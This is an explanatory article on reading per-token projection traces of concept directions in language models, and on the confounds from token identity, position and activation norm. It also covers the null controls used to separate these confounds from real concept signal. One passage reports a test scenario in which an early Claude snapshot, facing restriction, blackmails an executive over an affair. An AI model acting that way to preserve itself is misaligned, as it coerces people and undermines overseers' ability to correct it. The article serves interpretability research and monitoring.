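# Reading per-token projection traces in language models: token-level artifacts and null controls

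## How a projection trace is made and what can move it

A projection trace is a curve that tracks one concept, such as anger or flattery, as a language model processes a text. At each word or word fragment, a researcher measures how far the model's internal state points in a direction associated with the concept and plots the number. The method takes little compute and does not change the model. Many things besides anger can cause a peak in an anger trace, so it is easy to misread a peak as a moment when the model was angry.

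Several well-known projects use such directions. *Persona vectors* (2025) found directions for traits such as sycophancy (insincere flattery) and used them to monitor changes in a model's character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a chat model is from its default helpful persona and saw it drift away in some kinds of conversation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used them to color transcripts token by token.

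### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens: whole words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks, spaces. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, much as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes it,

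h(next layer) = h(this layer) + a + f

where a is the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward part. The running total that a token carries up the stack is the *residual stream*. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's *activation*, written h_t for token number t. Researchers usually settle on one layer for a trace. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used one about two thirds of the way up.

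Because each layer adds its output to the activation, a comma's activation halfway through the model still contains some information about the comma itself, its position in the text, and whatever attention has brought in from earlier words. If the model represents a concept, that representation is another term in the same sum.

### From example texts to a curve

Take anger. The researcher first collects texts that express it and texts that do not, as alike as possible in other respects. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write the texts itself: short stories on 100 topics, twelve per topic for each emotion. The researcher then runs the model over every text, records the activations and averages them over the tokens, so that each text becomes a single vector. In the emotion study this average began at the 50th token, by which point the feeling should be apparent. Averaging again, now over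 texts, gives one mean for the positive examples, m₊, and one for the negative examples, m₋. The difference between them points from "not angry" toward "angry", and dividing it by its own length gives a *concept direction* of length one:

v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

This recipe is called the *difference of means*, and its versions differ mainly in what m₋ averages. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as using the mean of a contrasting group of responses. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean across all their emotions, then removed components common in neutral text. Lu and colleagues took the model's mean activation in its default persona and subtracted its mean activation while playing characters such as a bard or a ghost.

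Then comes the reading. The model writes a new text, and for every token it generates the researcher computes the dot product

p_t = h_t · v

which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Because v has length one, p_t is the length of the shadow that h_t casts on the line through v, with a minus sign if the shadow falls on the far side. The sequence p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on, plotted over the tokens, is the *projection trace*. Its units depend on the model and the layer, and zero on this scale does not mean "no anger".

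### Learned from averages, read at single tokens

Most of the trouble with traces arises because the direction comes from averages over whole passages (1,200 per emotion in the Claude study), while each point on the curve comes from a single token.

Suppose anger raises the projection by 1 unit on every token of a text, while other variation between tokens has a standard deviation of 4. At any one token, the rise is a quarter of the noise. If the tokens vary independently, the average over 200 of them has a standard deviation of 4/√200, or about 0.28, so the same rise is about three and a half times the noise. Real tokens are not independent, so averaging helps less than this, but it still helps. A direction can therefore sort texts almost perfectly even when the concept accounts for very little of the visible movement in a trace.

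It is easy to miss this, because the text-level score and the trace come from the same numbers. The average of a trace equals the projection of the averaged activation:

(p_1 + … + p_T) / T = (average of h_1 … h_T) · v

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, score whole texts by averaging first and then projecting (the right-hand side). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scoring every token and then averaging (the left-hand side), which also produces heat maps of single tokens. Such a classifier's accuracy is measured on the average, so it is not evidence that any particular token's score is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that single-token scores are right, because pooling over a sequence recovers information that no single position retains.

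Directions also transfer poorly between kinds of token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token of a text, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. These directions separated the classes less well this way than when read only at the last token. The paper's proposed explanation is that intermediate tokens have their own class means and spread. The experiment went from one position to many, whereas most traces go from many to one. It also did not test a direction estimated from all the tokens, so it shows a failure of transfer but leaves open how well token-level fitting would work.

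The most direct evidence comes from Hollowell (2026), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, which repeated the emotion study on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Hollowell ran 171 emotion vectors over about 25 million tokens of ordinary text and noted where each vector peaked. For 90 of the 171, the highest token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, whitespace or a function word. The passages around the peaks mostly fit the emotion, so the vectors did detect emotional text. Hollowell calls the vectors "a confounded instrument at the single-token level", which seems fair.

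Lu and colleagues avoid much of this by averaging over each turn of a conversation before they plot. *Emo-H2A* (2026) instead updates a robot's face with each new token, based on that token's projection onto three emotional axes. It first scales every activation to length one because activation lengths drift along a text.

### A sum of five parts

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the causes of a movement apart. Write each activation as

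h_t = overall mean + token-identity part + position part + concept part + remainder

The overall mean is what all activations at that layer share. The token-identity part is what a particular token, such as a comma, adds in any text. The position part is what a particular position, such as the second, adds whatever token is there. The concept part is the part we want to measure. The remainder is everything else, including topic, grammar and the model's next-word prediction. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, p_t, the height of the curve at token t, is the sum of five numbers, one for each part.

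The sum also shows why a good direction can give a bad trace. Subtracting m₋ from m₊ removes the overall mean, because both sets contain it. If the two sets have similar lengths and use similar words at similar rates, the position and token-identity parts roughly cancel too, leaving mostly the concept. At reading time there is no second text to subtract, so the projection onto v includes every part of h_t. The parts for commas or early positions may not be orthogonal to v, in which case they shift the trace. If the angry stories also used more exclamation marks, the token-identity parts did not fully cancel, and v itself points partly toward exclamation marks.

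The shared part of an activation can dominate a reading by itself. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) used the model's vocabulary to list the words that single activations favor. At intermediate layers, the lists were mostly generic tokens that the model would predict after almost any input. The distinctive content appeared only after Tuomi subtracted the activation for a closely matched prompt.

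Real activations may not split this neatly. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) divides activations into an overall mean, a position part, a context part (the average for each text) and a remainder, and finds that this division suits some models better than others. On the same collection of web text, the size of the position part relative to the mean-subtracted activations was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. The division has no separate part for token identity. A concept that comes and goes within one text would fall partly in the remainder.

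Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested a sum closer to the five-part one. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences and checked whether an activation equals the mean at its position, plus a vector for the hidden task, plus a vector for the current token. They then measured the interaction, which is the share of the variation between task–token combinations that addition misses. It never exceeded 1.3 percent in a dice-rolling experiment, but it reached 42 and 51 percent in the last two layers with sequences from Markov chains, where each token depends on the one before. If a trace had an interaction that large, a comma would contribute differently in an angry text than in a calm one, and no single correction for commas would be right. The parts may also partly cancel. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*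 (2026) reports a cosine of about −0.35 between the token's own contribution and the context's, as if context partly overwrote the token. The sum is therefore useful for listing what might move a trace, but it should not be read as a description of how the model works.

### A peak on a comma

In this example, a model answers a request with "Sure, I can help.", which is six tokens, and a researcher projects the activation at each token onto a direction for anger. The numbers are invented, as is their split into parts, which nobody sees in practice.

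| Token | Overall mean | Token identity | Position | Concept | Remainder | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| , | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **4.6** |
| I | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| can | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| help | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| . | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.0 |

The plotted curve is the last column. It jumps at the comma, sinks through "help" and rises again at the period, and a reader in the mood for a story could see a flash of irritation, mastered and then returning. The concept column is flat. But suppose that the comma's token-identity part were 0.1 and its concept part 1.8. The projection would still be 4.6, the curve would be the same to the last decimal, and the flash of irritation would be real. No amount of staring at the trace can tell these two cases apart.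 The rival explanations for the comma are:

- Commas project high on this direction in any text.
- Early tokens project high, whatever they are.
- The activation vector is longer here. The projection equals the length of h_t times the cosine of its angle to v, so a longer vector at the same angle raises the curve (and scales all five parts at once).
- A few coordinates of the activation are enormous, and v has some weight on them.
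- The comma carries a summary of the words before it, so that the reading belongs to the clause and only happens to sit on the punctuation mark.
- The activation reflects the words that are about to come.
- Almost any direction, including one drawn at random, would peak at this token.
- The model's representation of anger did rise at this point.

Several of these can hold together.

### Three claims that a trace may serve

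Even if we have ruled out the mundane explanations and the concept part has moved, what we learn depends on which of three claims the trace is meant to support: that the text is about the concept, that the model represents the concept at this point, or that the model's own stance has changed.

In a trace from the emotion study, the "desperate" vector is high in two places, possibly for different reasons. In the test scenario, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. It learns that the executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair, and it ends up blackmailing him. The vector rises sharply on an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair private. The model very plausibly represents desperation there, but the desperation is the executive's. The vector is high again later, while the assistant reasons about having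 seven minutes left. A change in the model's own stance is a plausible explanation here, but the words it is writing are also urgent, and a curve that merely followed urgent words would be high too.

Sofroniew and colleagues found this to be the general pattern. Their vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words, and are not by themselves a lasting record of how any character feels, including the assistant. Whose emotion a value reflects depends on the token where it is read. In eight test conversations, values at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, correlated at 0.87 with the average over the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the punctuation that ended the user's message. The other speaker's emotion has a separate set of directions, nearly at right angles to those for the current speaker.

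A model may also represent a concept without acting on it. Khan and colleagues point out that a model may encode information associated with an emotion but not use it when judging the sentiment of a text.

The claim about stance needs a stricter definition. A *stance shift* is a sustained change in how the model represents a concept as applying to what the model is doing, beyond what the words and their positions explain. This excludes the lone comma, where the change isn't sustained, and the executive's email, where the concept doesn't apply to what the model is doing.

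Even a large, lasting change in representation can fall short of this. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then used *teacher forcing*, in which a model processes a fixed text instead of writing its own, to run Gemma 3 over a ready-made conversation about machine consciousness. By the end, the factual and non-factual answers to questions on that topic had swapped sides along the direction, while answers to general science questions had mostly stayed on their original sides. The researchers suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation cues. They also warn against assuming that a direction keeps its meaning as the context grows, so a long trace may measure something different at the end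 than it did at the start.

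## Words, numerals and punctuation that raise the trace

The most ordinary reason a trace changes between tokens is that the tokens are different words. This is the token-identity part of the five-part sum.

### How a token's identity reaches the projection

The residual stream starts out as the token's embedding, a fixed vector that is the same for every comma in every text. Because the layers only add to it, h_t · v always includes the embedding's own dot product with v. Later layers can cancel the embedding, and to some extent they seem to. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that the cosine between a token's activation and its original embedding drops substantially by the middle layers, because attention mixes in other positions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts lead to different activations, and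 they reconstructed exact input texts from activations alone. The two results are compatible because a small component of the activation is enough to identify a token, and that component need not point the same way as the embedding. How far commas lie along an anger direction still has to be measured.

Much of the token-identity part is the network's standard response to the token rather than the embedding, and a good deal of that response concerns what usually comes next. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the smallest set of parameters that predicts the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, a small open model, 0.17 percent of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to reach a correlation of 0.959 with simple word-pair statistics. Most of these parameters are in the first feed-forward layer. The first layer as a whole sharply rotates activations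 away from the current token and toward predicting the next one.

This matters for emotion traces because emotion directions overlap with predictions of emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "desperate" vector directly raises the model's scores for "urgent" and "bankrupt" as next words. A word like "feeling", which emotion words often follow, could therefore project high on several emotion directions whatever the text is about.

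Token identity can account for much of what an activation contains. In the small transformers that Yan and colleagues studied, the hidden task and the current token together explained most of the variation between activations late in a sequence. A language model processing an email has to represent far more information, so these two factors may explain less of the variation in its activations.

### What a direction absorbs from its example texts

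The example texts can also bias v toward particular words, as with the exclamation marks earlier. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which constructs contrasting texts automatically, lists length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and task framing as common differences between positive and negative examples, besides the concept itself.

For vocabulary we can write the effect down. Let e_w be the token-identity part of token w, and let f₊(w) and f₋(w) be the shares of w among all tokens in the positive and the negative texts. The difference of means then contains the term

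Σ_w (f₊(w) − f₋(w)) e_w

with the sum running over the vocabulary.

Even a small imbalance in token frequency can distort the trace badly. In an invented example, exclamation marks make up 3 percent of the tokens in the angry stories and 1 percent in the calm ones, and their token-identity part has length 20. Anger itself adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to it. The difference of means then has length 1 along anger and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 along exclamation marks. After scaling v to length one, anger raises a token's projection by 0.93, while an exclamation mark raises it by 7.4. Averaged over whole texts, exclamation marks add only 0.15 to the gap between angry and calm, but on the trace each one raises the projection eight times as much as anger does.

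Researchers try to prevent this by keeping emotion words out of their texts. The original emotion stories and Hollowell's regenerated ones were both supposed to avoid naming their emotion, and Hollowell found no violation in a sample of 300. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) offers matched pairs of emotional and neutral texts with no emotion keywords in either, so a direction that separates them cannot be relying on such keywords. It could still rely on words like "heart" or "breath". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this at the token level in classifiers trained to recognize relations between things. For the relation "crosses", the score often peaked on the word "crosses" but also rose on "bridge".

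Another precaution is to change which model writes the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two story collections, each written by a different model, to separate the geometry of the model under study from quirks of the texts. According to Hollowell, the correlation with human ratings of arousal (how intense an emotion is) peaked at 0.17 to 0.21 with one collection and at 0.41 to 0.45 with the other.

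### Where 171 emotion vectors peak

Hollowell's replication in Gemma 2 27B contains the fullest measurement of where such directions peak. Hollowell began it after noticing, while choosing passages for a figure, that most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" contained no relevant emotion. For example, a patent for a combustion engine ranked near the top for both emotions. The high values were on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't" and on citations.

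Hollowell sorted the peaks by type of token. The corpus had 47,274 documents and 25.1 million tokens, from two general text collections and two sets of chatbot conversations. The activations came from layer 31 of 46.

| Token at the highest peak | Vectors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 36 | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 23 | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 20 | 11.7% |
| Function word | 11 | 6.4% |
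| Anything else | 81 | 47.4% |

The first four rows are the 90 vectors already mentioned, or 52.6 percent of the total. The rate was still 48.4 percent over the top 20 passages for each vector, 3,420 in all, so the result does not depend on the single highest token. The 52.6 percent is a minimum because Hollowell did not judge the remaining 81 peaks, since a word like "pounding" might describe a heart or a hammer. The vectors had already been through the cleanup that Sofroniew and colleagues found to reduce fluctuation from token to token.

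The 52.6 percent rate is lower than the rate for random directions. When Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same classification, 66.0 percent of their peaks fell on numerals, punctuation, whitespace or function words, compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors in that comparison. (How to draw random directions fairly is a separate problem.) The emotion vectors therefore peak on content words more often than random directions do, and most of what looks like a defect of emotion vectors is a general property of extreme projections in this corpus.

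I would not lean hard on the size of the gap. → 

The emotion vectors are far from independent, which weakens the estimate that 14.5 points is nearly three standard errors. That estimate counts one peak per direction and treats all the peaks as independent. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family have the same highest token, a digit in one chatbot conversation. The top-20 lists of sixteen fear vectors have 320 places but only 72 distinct peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 passages. Some of this overlap is expected because the vectors are nearly parallel ("afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987). Even so, ten joy traces peaking together are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

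Random directions may favor such tokens partly because some tokens have very long activation vectors, and a very long vector has a large projection onto almost any direction. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes tokens whose activations are ten to a hundred times longer than any others. The first token of every text is one, and in Qwen3-8B there is sometimes another. In texts from the Pile, which Hollowell also used, this other token is usually a digit. The Qwen3-8B result does not establish whether the same happens with digits in Gemma 2.

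In Hollowell's data, the numeral at the peak is the 1 in placeholders such as NAME_1, which replace people's names in one of the conversation sets. Hollowell's example is "NAME_1 was overjoyed". The 36 emotions that peak this way include embarrassed, humiliated, outraged and grateful, which all involve how one person regards another, so their passages tend to mention people. The digit completes the name, and the model might gather information about that person there. The activation at the digit cannot summarize "was overjoyed", though, because it depends only on the text up to and including that token. A high value there must come from earlier sentences, the model's prediction of what comes next, or the digit itself.

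Hollowell also checked whether the peak falls on the emotion's own name. Of the 3,420 top documents, 148 contained the name, and the peak fell on it in 9 of those, or 6.1 percent. This makes the peak a poor way to locate the word, though still much better than chance, since the documents behind these lists average about 1,150 tokens. The rate may be low partly because the training stories never used the emotion's name, so the name could not contribute to the vector.

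The top token for a given emotion depends on the corpus, so the overall rates are more likely to hold for other corpora than any single peak. An automated audit reproduced the 52.6 percent figure from released data. It did not cover the random-direction and own-name figures, which require text that Hollowell could not redistribute.

### How much is in the words alone

To test how much vocabulary alone could account for, Hollowell built 171 emotion vectors from the token embeddings of the same 205,200 stories, using the same recipe but without running any of the network's layers. Like the sum over the vocabulary above, these vectors depend only on which tokens occur and how often, so word order and context have no effect on them.

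| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the geometry to layer 31 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

The top row compares the full pattern of distances between emotions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Word choice therefore provides much of the map of emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple embedding model to show similar structure. Arousal is the exception, and the layers seem to build most of it.

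The baseline shows that a sensible arrangement of emotions, with fear near panic and far from joy, is poor evidence that a trace reflects anything deeper than words. However, 0.882 is not the share of an emotion vector that is "just vocabulary", because two sets of vectors can have the same internal geometry and point in unrelated directions. Vocabulary and emotion are also not competing explanations here, since frightening stories use frightening words because they are frightening.

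A word's effect on the trace depends on the layer. In Gemma, the similarity to layer 31 stays near 0.89 for about the first twenty layers, barely higher than for the embeddings, and climbs to 0.98 between layers 22 and 26. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that early layers of Claude represent the emotional tone of words regardless of context. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence that later layers can reverse the sentiment reading at a word. It tracks negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", through GPT-2 small. With a difference-of-means direction, the reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and the tenth layer in 89 percent of 27 examples, so a trace from an early layer would have shown "doubt" as negative despite the negation.

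### Commas that hold real information

A peak on a comma may reflect real sentiment, even though the evidence above makes it look like an artifact. The best evidence for this comes from the same paper by Tigges and colleagues. They found that models collect some of a clause's sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, periods and names, and then read it from there. They call this summarization.

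One test used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and Pythia 2.8B had to say how one of them feels about an invitation. The researchers replaced activations from one story with activations from a story with the preferences flipped, while holding the attention pattern fixed so that the model could not shift attention to other tokens. Replacing the preference phrases but not the commas cut the model's preference for the right answer by 38 percent, and replacing only the commas cut it by 37 percent. Punctuation mattered more when the question was further away. The periods had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when the question followed directly, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

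A second test used real movie reviews that contained commas and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. Removing random directions from every token changed the result by less than 1 percent.

The most informative variant replaced each comma's whole activation with the average comma activation from the dataset. This keeps what commas have in common, the token-identity part, and discards what distinguishes one comma from another. Accuracy fell by 19 points, so these commas held information about their reviews beyond token identity.

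Later studies found similar results. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a model to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's activations. It did best with determiners and punctuation and worst with nouns. They also found that deleting such tokens from test questions lowered scores, but this is weaker evidence because text without articles is harder for anyone to read. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) blanked out tokens layer by layer in GPT-2. In some layers, the model did badly when only the question mark was blanked out, but did well when every token except the question mark was.

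Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, asked models to keep a concept in mind and followed the request with a fixed, unrelated sentence about Paris being the capital of France. They subtracted the average activation at each position of that sentence, and from what remained they could pick the right word out of 500 in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases across five models. The activations on the neutral tokens therefore contained information about the concept, which the method detected as a difference from those tokens' usual activations.

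### Why peaks cannot settle the matter

Hollowell's peaks fit both accounts. Suppose commas have a high token-identity component but don't summarize the clause, and an angry passage raises every token's value a little. The highest value in the corpus will then tend to fall on a comma in an angry passage, where the two contributions add up. The same would happen if commas did summarize the clause's anger. The peaks therefore don't favor either account, even though the passages around them mostly suit the emotion.

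If summaries were the main reason for peaks on structural tokens, one might expect emotion vectors to favor those tokens more than random directions do. They favor them less, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because random directions may peak there for other reasons, such as very long activation vectors at those tokens.

An intervention could show whether the peaks at structural tokens have a function. Hollowell proposes removing or replacing the emotion directions only at those tokens in ordinary text, then checking whether the surrounding region still reads as emotional and whether the model's predictions change. If the predictions get worse, the peaks contribute to them. Hollowell has not run this experiment, and the tests by Tigges and colleagues concern sentiment in much smaller models.

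Even a positive result would not justify the usual way of reading a trace, which is to compare neighboring tokens. A comma may hold a summary of its clause and also have a high token-identity part, and the projection adds the two. The difference between a comma and the word next to it then mostly reflects the kind of token, although comparing commas with each other can still reveal something about their clauses.

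### Regions, and a table of token averages

Hollowell concludes that whole regions of a trace are informative even where single peaks mislead. Each vector's projection is at least 1.01 standard deviations higher on its own stories than on ordinary text, with a median of 2.08, though a gap was likely because the vectors came from those stories. More independent evidence comes from natural text, where emotions with similar vectors also rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two patterns. Dropping every token on which any emotion exceeded its own 99th percentile lowered the correlation only to 0.894, so the pattern barely depends on the peaks.

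Averaging over a region works better for some concepts than for others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, averaging over a whole review was no worse than reading the last token for sentiment, but averaging over an answer was worse for truthfulness. The proposed reason is that sentiment is spread across a review.

Anyone who still wants to look at single tokens can do an easy check. They can run the model over a large amount of text that is neutral about the concept, project every token onto v, and average the projections separately for each token type, such as commas, "I" or the digit 1. The table below applies this check to the earlier example, "Sure, I can help.", again with invented numbers.

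| Token | Average on neutral text | Value in the trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| , | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| I | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| can | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| help | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| . | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Most of the comma's height on the trace is typical of any comma. In the rival version of the example, where the flash of irritation was real, commas would average only 2.1 on neutral text, and this one would be 2.5 above that average. The table is needed to distinguish the two cases because the trace would look the same in both.

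*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) also treats tokens this way. It adds a lookup table with one vector per token to a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned features), so that the features don't have to encode which token is present. It initializes the table by running each token alone after the start-of-text marker. This is faster than averaging over real text, but it measures every token at the same unusual position.

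The neutral text should resemble the text under study, since digits may score differently in chat logs than in patents. Rare tokens need to be pooled with similar ones to get a reliable average. If a token type's projections have a standard deviation of 4, it takes 64 occurrences to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.5. A high average is not always an artifact. "Furious" will score high on an anger direction in almost any text, as it should if the question is what the text is about. The word's average score needs to be subtracted only for claims about the model's stance, and subtracting it properly raises other problems.

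"Sure" now has the largest difference in the table, although its average is low and it expresses no more anger than the words around it. Most of the difference comes from its position at the start of the reply.

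## Position in the text and the length of the activation vector

Early tokens can project differently from later ones partly because of their position and partly because their activation vectors can be much longer.

### Length times angle

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Since v has length one,

p_t = ‖h_t‖ × cos θ_t

where ‖h_t‖ is the *activation norm*, the length of the activation vector, and θ_t is the angle between h_t and v. The cosine alone is the *cosine score*. A trace can therefore rise because the activation turned toward v or because it got longer.

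The projection and the cosine score can rank two tokens in opposite orders. For example, if one token's activation vector has norm 100 and cosine 0.05 with v, its projection is 5. If another's has norm 200 and cosine 0.03, its projection is 6. The second token is higher on the trace, although the first token's activation is more closely aligned with v.

An activation vector can grow longer with little change in what the model computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that in the usual design each layer rescales its input before working on it, so the layer's computation depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length. If an activation doubled in length without changing direction, its projection would double, but the next layer would compute nearly the same thing.

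### Growth from layer to layer

Activation norms increase with depth. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured a mean norm of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last layer. Norms grow because the layers add to the residual stream and nothing rescales it (*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, 2026).

Raw projections from different layers therefore cannot be compared on the same axis. With the same cosine of 0.02, a token would have a projection of 66 at layer 12 and 388 at layer 31, so a heat map of layers against tokens would mostly show the growth in norm. The growth is also uneven. Gemma's mean norm drops from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43, which would lower every projection by 14 percent if the angle stayed the same.

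For the same reason, thresholds don't carry over between models. Over the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied, the mean norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each of those layers, the mean norm was between 4.8 and 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama.

Differences in activation norm between layers cannot cause variation within a trace taken at a single layer. The relevant differences are those between tokens at that layer.

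### Differences between tokens at one layer

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured these differences in seven models, three quarters of the way through each model's layers. The table gives the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, averaged over ten text collections.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
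|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The middle column is so large mainly because of the first few tokens. The very first token has an extremely long activation vector and usually acts as an attention sink, a token that receives much attention regardless of its content. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports that the first token's norm is about 14 times the typical norm in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a ratio close to ten in GPT-2.

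The activation norm is much steadier across generated tokens in the instruction-tuned models, and for most of them its mean hardly changes with position in the reply. If the projection drifts slowly over a long reply from an instruction-tuned Llama or Qwen, the norm alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause. This inference does not extend to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Gemma is different, and Aparin and Gaintseva tentatively attribute this to where its architecture places the rescaling steps. At the last prompt token, the variation in its vector length ranges from 17 percent on biomedical questions to 88 percent on scientific papers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that norms are tightly concentrated in seven models, including Gemma models. It used 40 prompts per model and averaged over layers. Gemma's variation depends so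 much on the texts that one set of 40 prompts could easily give a figure at the low end of the range.

The same relative variation in norm moves a trace more when the trace is further from zero, because the norm multiplies the whole projection, including the part that all activations share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trace is around 40 and anger adds 1. If the norm varies with a standard deviation of 12.5 percent at a constant angle, the trace varies with a standard deviation of 5, which obscures the increase from anger. If the trace is around 2, the same variation in norm gives a standard deviation of only 0.25. When the projection is negative, a longer vector lowers the trace.

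### Concepts are in the angle

Aparin and Gaintseva also asked whether the norm carries any information about the concept. They used four collections of labeled texts, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each collection and model, they trained one linear classifier on the raw activations, one on the activations scaled to length one, and one on the norms alone.

Scaling made almost no difference. Across the 28 combinations of model and collection, the raw and scaled classifiers were never more than 0.9 percentage points apart, with accuracies from about 58 to 93 percent. The norm-only classifiers scored between 45 and 58 percent, where guessing would get about 50. Even in Gemma, with its variable norms, they were near chance. (On truthfulness they were above 50 percent in all seven models, so the norm may carry a little information there.)

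The experiment doesn't show that the norm can be ignored when reading raw traces. The paper takes its concept directions from the last prompt token and mentions no other token for the classifiers, so they were most likely given one activation per text, always from that position. In six of the seven models, norms at that position vary by less than 9 percent, which leaves little variation to disturb the raw classifier. A trace covers many tokens, and if these include the prompt, their activation norms can vary by several hundred percent.

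If anything, this finding is a reason to distrust raw traces. If the norm carries almost no information about the concept, then any movement it causes in the raw projection is noise with respect to the concept. Whether to plot the cosine score instead is a separate decision, and doing so has its own drawbacks.

The norm also affects how well the model predicts text. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations strongly toward a concept direction, the model's perplexity (higher means worse predictions) rose to 152 times its normal value. Making the rotated activations 20 percent longer reduced this to 84 times and barely changed the effect on the concept. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. Part of the explanation may be simpler. Later layers add outputs of about the same size regardless of the vector's length, so they rotate a long vector less than a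 short one.

### How models keep track of position

Most current models use rotary position encoding, which gives the attention mechanism the distance between two tokens but not their absolute positions. Information about absolute position still enters the model, and Ruscio and colleagues traced it to two sources in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. First, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so attention weights, which must sum to one, are spread over more tokens later in the text. Second, the first token can attend only to itself, so its activation is identical in every text that begins with the same token, and later tokens attend to this fixed vector.

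The effect of absolute position is strongest at the start of the text. In Llama 3.2 3B, absolute position explained 0.296 of the variance in attention scores for the first five tokens, beyond what distance explained. This fell to 0.032 for tokens 13 to 25 and to 0.003 after token 200. It is unknown how far these attention results carry over to projections onto an anger direction.

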